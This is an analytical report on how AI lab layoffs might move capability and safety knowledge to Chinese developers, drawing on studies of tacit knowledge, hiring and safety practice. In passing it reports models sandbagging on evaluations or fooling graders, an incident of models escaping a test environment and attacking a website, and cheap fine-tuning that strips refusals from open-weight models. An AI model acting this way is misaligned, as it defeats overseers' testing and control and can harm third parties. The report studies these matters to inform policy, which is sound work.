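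Secrecy was part of the trouble. One scientist admitted that he told other laboratories the truth, but "not the whole truth". Even scientists who wanted to share everything couldn't, because they did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which would make the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Researchers who had seen another laboratory's laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

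Contact could also save people needless work. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought necessary. Another shaped its own with a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins studied a handful of laboratories and a device that cost at most about £2,000. He accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without help, and two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Most of the transfers needed only visits and calls, but a Chinese lab can't call OpenAI for advice, so hiring is one of the few kinds of contact open to it. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that nobody had succeeded by learning from a go-between who had not built the laser. By that standard, an engineer who trains models every day would be a better source than a famous director who stopped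 years ago.

Nuclear weapons programmes are closer to frontier AI in scale. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of these programmes and on interviews with designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised some of their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay can't be attributed to missing know-how alone.

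A better comparison is Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, set up in 1952, which Dennis describes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Its designers had access to everything the original laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely for anyone.

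Livermore later produced counterevidence. In the 1960s it asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design, though they did not have to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

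Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. The same is probably true of AI. Chinese companies already train strong models, so they would not depend on a displaced researcher, though she could save them time and computing.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Frontier labs' knowledge ranges from what anyone can read in a paper to what no single employee fully understands. The table groups this knowledge by how it can leave a lab. Its entries for how fast each kind loses value are rough judgements, because nobody has measured this.

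| Knowledge | How it travels | How fast it ages | What a new employer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers, open-weight models, public code | Over years, but rivals have it too | Competent engineers |
| Settings, data mixtures, failed experiments | In one person's memory | Within months to two years | A similar model, and chips to check the claim |
| Judgement about what to try | With the person, through daily work | Over several years, if she keeps practising | A senior role for her, and chips for experiments |
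| Team routines and software | With a group, and only in part | With each new generation of chips or software | Several of the team, similar hardware, time to rebuild |

A researcher can tell a rival lab which published results held up when her own lab tried them. The rival can read the published methods itself, but it would take longer to learn which results hold up.

Training settings and data mixtures are often short enough to remember. A researcher might recall a large run's learning rate, which determines how much training changes the model's parameters at each step, or roughly what share of the training text was code. But a learning rate that suits one network can ruin the training of another, and the share of code is of limited use without the filters that removed the bad code. Many of these facts are also trade secrets.

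Judgement lasts longer because it doesn't depend on one recipe. Researchers constantly have to judge whether an improvement that works in a small model will also work in a large one. Someone who has seen fifty such improvements, many of which failed in larger models, will probably guess better than someone who has seen five. Weapons laboratories relied on similar experience. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

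Infrastructure engineers' knowledge is harder to move, because much of it is spread among colleagues and tied to the lab's own tools. It also depends on the hardware, so an engineer who has spent years optimizing for Nvidia chips would have a lot to relearn at a Chinese company that used Huawei's.

The value of a year-old training recipe depends on who receives it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, a year-old recipe needs about 2.8 times as much computing as a current one, and a two-year-old recipe needs eight times as much. The year-old recipe would be useless to a lab at the frontier, but it would cut computing needs by nearly two-thirds at a lab two years behind. A laid-off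 researcher who spent a year looking for work might therefore become far less useful to DeepSeek but remain very useful to a weaker company.

### What one failed experiment is worth

Suppose a lab invents a new design for part of a language model that improves models with one billion parameters. To test it at a larger size, the lab trains two models with 30 billion parameters, one with the new design and one without. The improvement disappears, so the lab drops the idea.

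A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word). If the lab trained each model on 600 billion tokens, each would need about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 75,000 hours to train one model. The pair would take 150,000 chip-hours, which would cost $300,000 at $2 an hour.

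No company would hire a researcher for knowing that one result. But if she remembered 50 such failures, they would represent 7.5 million chip-hours, or about $15 million. That is more than two and a half times the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported using for the full training of its V3 model, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025).

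The saving would be smaller in practice, because a rival would not have tried all 50 ideas anyway. It might also repeat the promising ones, since an experiment can fail because of a bug or a clash with something else in the model. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, it described two approaches that had failed and warned that this did not show they couldn't work. A rival that relied too heavily on a newcomer's memory of failed experiments could abandon a good idea.

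### Moving alone or with a team

The best-known study of whether talented people can repeat their success elsewhere is *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004). It followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78American investment banks between 1988 and 1996, using a magazine's annual rankings in which professional investors rated analysts on criteria such as forecasts and written reports. Of the analysts who changed firms, 46% did poorly the following year. On average, the performance of those who moved fell by about 20% and had not recovered five years later.

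How well analysts performed after a move depended heavily on the new employer. Those who moved between firms with similar resources recovered after two years, while those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller firm did worst. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that performance declined especially sharply among people who moved alone. Those who brought colleagues with them, or joined a better-equipped firm, showed no significant decline.

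Even a group that moves together can fail at a weaker employer. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its share business took 70 people to County NatWest, a British-owned firm trying to expand in America. Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business. An AI team from a bankrupt lab might likewise achieve little at a company with too few chips.

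Analysts who changed banks usually kept the same clients, covered the same industry and stayed in New York. A researcher who moved from San Francisco to Hangzhou would have to adapt to much more. On the other hand, investors may rate an analyst partly on the bank's reputation and sales staff, so the rankings may exaggerate how much worse the analysts' own work became.

Inventors are a closer comparison to AI researchers. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) studied American inventors who had lost a regular collaborator to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4% less than similar inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was about 15% lower. Good collaborators are evidently hard to replace, even for someone who keeps the same job.

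None of this measures how much the new employer learns, and a newcomer can do worse work than before while teaching her colleagues a lot. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal used patent citations to measure how much companies built on a recruit's earlier inventions, and found that hiring the recruit more than tripled that use. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own work, and her share did not shrink quickly. So companies acquire knowledge by hiring, but a good part of it stays with the recruit, and a rival that only interviewed a displaced researcher for two days would miss that part.

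### Liang Mong-song at SMIC

The example people cite most often is Liang Mong-song, who was a senior research director at the chipmaker TSMC until 2009 and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from revealing TSMC's secrets. In October 2017 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made him co-chief executive.

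SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about two years after he arrived. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found SMIC chips made with a more advanced 7-nanometre process in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and in a Huawei phone in 2023.

Liang's share of the credit is harder to establish. Newspapers often give him most of it, and he made a similar claim in a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, writing that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done about a decade's work in three years. He had reason to stress his importance, because the letter was part of a dispute with the board, and he stayed in the end. SMIC also had heavy state backing and had been developing a 14-nanometre process since 2015 with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre Imec. It might have made the same progress without him, but probably more slowly.

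Liang had left TSMC more than eight years before he joined SMIC, yet his experience was still valuable because SMIC was so far behind. In 2017 TSMC was making 10-nanometre chips, while SMIC's most advanced were 28-nanometre. The best Chinese AI labs are much closer to the frontier, so they would have less use for old knowledge. Chipmakers also keep far more of their methods secret than AI researchers have. Both differences suggest that one person would matter less in AI.

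### Yao Shunyu at Tencent and Wu Yonghui at ByteDance

CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) presents Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent as a sign that Chinese companies are adopting American goals. In December 2025 Tencent made him chief scientist and put him in charge of departments for language models and computing infrastructure. In 2026 he told a Beijing audience that he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities).

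His appointment and aims are known, but no public evidence shows which OpenAI methods, if any, Tencent learned from him. His best-known work before OpenAI includes ReAct, a technique in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. He published it as a doctoral student, so Tencent could have used it without hiring him. He doesn't seem to be simply copying OpenAI, since CNBC reports that he favours smaller models for China and more consistent performance on basic tasks. Tencent has also hired a group from ByteDance's Seed unit, and outsiders can't separate their contribution from his.

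Wu Yonghui was a vice president of research at Google DeepMind before he took charge of research at ByteDance's Seed unit in February 2025. ByteDance was already a serious AI developer and had released Doubao 1.5 Pro, a strong language model, the month before. Seed has since released several well-regarded models, which press profiles tend to connect with Wu, and has lost dozens of specialists. It would be unfair to give him all the credit for the models or all the blame for the departures without knowing which projects he started or stopped.

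The careers of Liang, Yao and Wu are therefore weak evidence of how much technical knowledge moved. They better show how much employers value such people, since all three were put in charge of large groups. A mid-level engineer laid off by OpenAI would not get that authority. If she remembered that a popular idea had failed, she would still have to convince a manager who didn't know her.

### How DeepSeek managed with researchers trained in China

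DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a company can build excellent models without many people from American labs. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, to look up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers or universities they could identify, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

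The pattern held as DeepSeek grew. In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart covered two more papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had worked and studied only in China. The 80 with some American experience were cited more than the rest, and most were now in China. Johnston and Zegart infer that these people brought back methods they had learned in America, which is plausible, but affiliations can't show what anyone learned.

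Some of the American connections may be errors, because OpenAlex may have confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other scientists of the same name. The 2025 list includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell manufacturer, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. If these connections are errors, DeepSeek depends even less on American experience than it appears to.

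The real connections were mostly with universities, and Google is the only company on the list known for training frontier models. DeepSeek therefore seems to have learned to train its models from published research and its own experiments. It reported that no error in V3's training run was serious enough to make it repeat part of the run. If that is accurate, DeepSeek already had much of the practical skill that a laid-off pretraining researcher would offer. The studies show only that DeepSeek reached this level without hiring many such researchers, so one might still be useful to it.

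### Catching up with too few chips

The small gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones also suggests that rivals can keep up without insiders. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A company that can match a rival's model within seven months has little reason to pay a large sum for someone who knows how that model works. It would gain more from someone who knew what the rival planned to do next.

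But a short lag doesn't prove that hiring is unimportant, because people who moved may already account for some of the catching up. Developers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which can raise test scores without teaching the developers how the stronger model was made. And a model can match another on a test yet do worse on long, messy tasks.

Computing power is often a bigger obstacle for Chinese labs than knowledge. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next models.

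This shortage makes some of a displaced researcher's knowledge more valuable and some of it useless. The two 30-billion-parameter models in the earlier example would take 15 hours to train on 10,000 chips but nearly two weeks at a lab with only 500 to spare, so knowing in advance that the idea fails would help the smaller lab far more. Experience of running 100,000 chips at once would not help it until it had that many. Chinese companies short of computing should therefore want people who know which experiments to skip more than people who know how to run the largest ones.

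### When AI systems do the research

This could change as AI takes over more of the work. According to CNBC, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that frontier models were close to being able to improve themselves without human oversight. In the company's research departments, AI agents already run for far more hours than people work.

Much of what agents do well is the practical work that once made an engineer hard to replace, such as writing training code and finding out why a run has slowed. A Chinese company with good agents would have less reason to hire someone for those skills. Similarly, according to Dennis, copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction required a technician with "golden hands" until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy.

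A lab's agents may absorb its know-how without making it available to anyone outside the lab. They can search every past experiment and use tools that only the lab has. A researcher who leaves loses access to them, much as star analysts lost a big bank's support when they left. A researcher who relied more on the agents would be able to do less elsewhere.

Judgement could become more valuable, at least for a while. If agents can write the code for a thousand experiments but the lab has enough chips for only fifty, choosing the right fifty matters more. Weapons designers had powerful computer simulations by the 1990s, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that these did not remove the need for human judgement. This advantage would end if agents became better than people at choosing experiments, but until then a few senior researchers may hold the most useful knowledge. Labs are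 also hiring fewer juniors, so fewer people are gaining the experience that builds this judgement.

A deep layoff could then release fewer people with rare knowledge, though each might matter more. It is less clear how much they would remember. A researcher directing agents may oversee more experiments in a month than she used to run in a year, but if the agents also analyse the results, she may never learn why most of the experiments failed.

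## Whether safety knowledge would move and be used

Rivals have less reason to hire a researcher who knows how to find dangerous behaviour in a model than one who remembers why an experiment failed. Knowledge of failed experiments can save a new employer money, while safety findings may cost it money because they could delay a release. For the same reason, the employer has less reason to listen to safety researchers after hiring them. Their knowledge would make its models safer only if safety staff are among the people who move, the employer gives them authority and access to its models, and what they know suits those models.

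### What safety researchers know

Much of the method for testing dangerous capabilities is public. To test whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks, evaluators build a simulated network, write tasks of increasing difficulty, give the model a hacker's tools and count how often it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, the software it uses to run such tests, so any developer can set one up.

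Low scores are harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, struggled with a faulty tool, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Someone who has tested several unreleased models can better judge how long to keep trying before accepting a low score.

Other safety work also combines public methods with private experience.

| Work | What anyone can read or download | What people learn mainly on the job |
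|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Test software, many tasks, labs' summaries of results | How to get a model's best performance and spot a misleading score |
| Training models to behave as intended | The main training methods | Which fixes have side effects, and how models learn to fool graders |
| Interpreting a model's internals | Methods, and tools for smaller open-weight models | Which findings hold up in the largest models |
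| Securing parameters against theft | General lists of attacks and defences | Where a particular lab's defences are weak |
| Responding to incidents | Companies' accounts of what happened | What to shut down first, and which records to trust |

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's parameters and sets out five levels of protection. A Chinese or French developer can follow that advice without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

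Incident response probably depends most on experience, because few people have done it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The staff who responded know things that a written account would probably leave out.

### Whether labs cut safety staff first

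During the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, several companies dismissed people who worked on the social harms of AI. Twitter cut nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Both companies were cutting thousands of other jobs, and these teams did not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The cuts show that safety teams could lose jobs in a bust, but they don't show that those teams would be cut before others.

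OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly, mostly without layoffs. In May 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both team leaders resigned. It said it would spread the work across its research groups, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). That October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

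In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also oversees research, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job, according to Constantin.

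OpenAI was growing throughout this period and could find other work for these people, but a lab short of cash might not be able to. Such a lab would still need some safety staff, partly because European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It would probably keep the people who test the next release and protect its parameters, and cut those who study problems that are years away.

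If so, most laid-off safety researchers would be alignment and interpretability specialists, whose work is already the most widely published. Testers and security engineers, who have more unpublished knowledge, would become available in large numbers only if a lab closed.

### Where departing safety staff have gone

Most of the well-known people who left OpenAI's safety teams stayed in the field and in the West. Several joined Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety (Gizmodo). Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, joined in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August, saying he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" (Fortune (2024)). In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, went to work for Leike at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI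 safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

In the other direction, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as its head of preparedness, a job it had advertised with base pay of up to $555,000 (Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). So labs were paying senior safety specialists very well, at least during the boom.

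Others started their own organizations. Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment's other leader, founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Miles Brundage, who ran AGI Readiness, set up a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) mentions that Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Weng is of Chinese origin and took her first degree at Peking University, but she stayed in California.

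A few researchers have joined governments. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano and, briefly, Collin Burns joined the US government's AI testing centre.

There is no well-known case of a safety specialist leaving a Western frontier lab for a Chinese developer. The publicised moves involve people who make models more capable. Tian Yonglong, for example, left OpenAI to lead Tencent's work on models that handle both images and text. Local media described him as the second researcher Tencent had hired from OpenAI, after Yao Shunyu (The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*). Moves by safety specialists to independent open-weight developers also seem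 to be rare. Junior evaluators may have made either move without press coverage.

Nearly all of these people resigned during a boom, when Anthropic was hiring and investors would fund almost any start-up with a famous founder. If several labs were cutting staff at once, a researcher in Leike's position would have fewer places to go, and a Chinese offer might look better than it did in 2024.

### What a new employer would let them do

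ByteDance made such an offer in October 2026, when its Seed unit set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The state-backed newspaper The Paper called it the first standalone safety department at a Chinese frontier lab. The planned work includes safety training at several stages of a model's development, automated searches for weaknesses, and tools to monitor and explain what models do.

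Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. In 2023, OpenAI similarly promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. ByteDance may do better, but its announcement is weak evidence either way. The team would also need the authority to delay a release, and AsiaOne's account mentions independent testing but not that authority.

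Safety jobs at other Chinese companies may involve different work. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers should test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political content, discrimination or personal rights. An evaluator who had tested models for help with biological weapons could end up checking how often a chatbot refuses questions about the Communist Party.

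Some Chinese developers already work on the same dangers as Western labs, though. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, which it wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. A researcher who moved there would have colleagues who understood her work, but she would have less to teach them.

Western governments can give evaluators access to unreleased models, but the evaluators' findings may not reach anyone who can use them. The Associated Press reports that the American testing centre, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. If the centre found a serious problem in a model, the public and other developers might never hear about it.

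### Which safeguards survive open release

Safety knowledge from a closed lab may not suit an open-weight developer, because many safeguards work only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. OpenAI can screen what users ask ChatGPT, watch for suspicious patterns, ban people and withdraw a faulty model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these checks, and the developer can't recall the copy.

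Filters are the clearest example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers from 86% to 4.4%. But a person running a downloaded model could leave the filters out. The same limit applies to DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the model's own safety was moderate, and that the filtering system on its hosted service improved safety considerably.

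Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its parameters, so anyone who downloads the parameters also gets the refusals. But the refusals are cheap to remove. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model on a single chip for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

The effect of removing dangerous material before pretraining seems to last longer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The effect persisted through as many as 300 million tokens of further training intended to teach the models the subject, and they did about as well as ordinary models at other things. But they could still use dangerous information if someone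 put it in the prompt, and much larger models might infer some of the missing material.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterward. The tests also have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. Few evaluators have run tests like that on a frontier-sized model, so those who have would be useful to DeepSeek or Moonshot if either company wanted to run them.

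A pretraining researcher who knows how to filter data could therefore do more for the safety of an open-weight model than a specialist in monitoring users. The monitoring specialist would still be useful on the company's own chatbot. Security engineers could protect a model's parameters from theft until the company published them, and could continue to protect any models it kept private.

Open release also lets safety specialists help without changing employer. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISSI has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISSI could download both without the developers' permission. But outsiders usually get to test an open-weight model only after release, when the developer can no longer decide to withhold it. NDTV adds that the agency has revealed little about how it runs these tests, so Chinese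 developers may not be able to repeat them.

### Would movement spread more safety or more capability?

People who favour movement can reasonably argue that a few safety specialists would be enough. One experienced evaluator can design tests that a dozen colleagues then run on every new model. A developer that has never looked for deceptive behaviour might learn a lot from its first evaluator, while a hundredth training engineer would add less to its models' abilities. Once the developer published test results, its customers and competitors might come to expect them.

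The numbers are less encouraging. If 300 researchers moved to ten Chinese companies in equal numbers, each company would gain 30. The total of 300 is close to the high estimate in the earlier example of 3,000 layoffs.

| Safety share of the 300 | Safety specialists | Per employer | Other researchers per safety specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | 4 |

Six people could form a small testing team. One or two could give advice but could not cover all five kinds of work described above. If the 15 specialists were divided equally among those kinds, only three would be security experts, so at least seven of the ten companies would have none. The specialists would probably cluster at a few companies. ByteDance, for example, could fill all ten of its new posts from the 15, leaving five people for the other nine companies.

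Neither percentage comes from data, because nobody has published the share of safety specialists among people moving to China. All the prominent recent movers discussed in this report worked on capabilities, which makes 5% look more realistic than 20%. A layoff might raise the share if labs cut safety teams deeply. But many safety researchers entered the field because they worry about an AI race, and some of them would refuse to join another competitor at any salary.

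Counting safety specialists separately also understates what a capabilities team would gain by hiring them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, came partly from safety research. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. Similarly, someone who stops models cheating on their training tasks makes them more honest and better at the tasks.

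Some skills, such as investigating a suspected break-in or telling whether a model is hiding an ability, do little to help a developer train more capable models. A Chinese developer would gain most in safety from people with those skills, but they are also the people a struggling lab would try hardest to keep.

On this evidence, a wave of moves to Chinese companies would probably spread more capability knowledge than safety knowledge. The moves could still leave everyone safer if the capability knowledge saved a strong lab only a few months and the safety knowledge gave it a working testing team. They would be more worrying if most of the 300 joined companies that had no testing team and did not want to build one.

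### If safety staff leave the field

Some safety researchers wouldn't join any rival. Several publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in one week in February 2026 (Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*). One of them, Sharma, had led the work on Anthropic's filters and said he hoped to study poetry. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*). A layoff would add people who didn't want to leave but couldn't find another safety job.

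Losing 50 safety researchers would do more damage than losing 50 pretraining engineers, because far fewer people do safety work. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, estimated that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He is a critic of the company and his categories were rough, but in a group that small, a dozen departures can remove most of what a lab knows about one subject. If funding recovered three years later, labs could train new evaluators, but those evaluators would have no experience of the failures their predecessors saw.

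Non-profit groups might keep some of these people in the field. In the boom, labs drew people away from such groups. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A bust could send people back if donors still had money. But many potential donors hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth would fall just as more researchers needed grants. Something similar happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, and its staff resigned, warning they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants.

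Publishing methods before a layoff would preserve part of the knowledge. Sharma's team had already described how its filters worked, so another lab could build similar ones without him. A lab could also release its test software, its data-filtering methods and a list of the safety ideas that had failed, which would give away little that helps train a stronger model. It should keep its test questions private, because they lose their value if models train on them, and also any full account of its security weaknesses, which would mainly help thieves. It could leave confidential copies of both with a government institute that already tests its models.

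Documents would still miss things that nobody had thought to write down. In the 2000s the American government tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, and found that it had kept few records and that almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had left. Engineers eventually made it again and discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not recognised. An AI lab could reduce this risk by having its evaluators run their tests with outsiders watching and asking questions. This would have to happen while the evaluators were still employees with access to the models.
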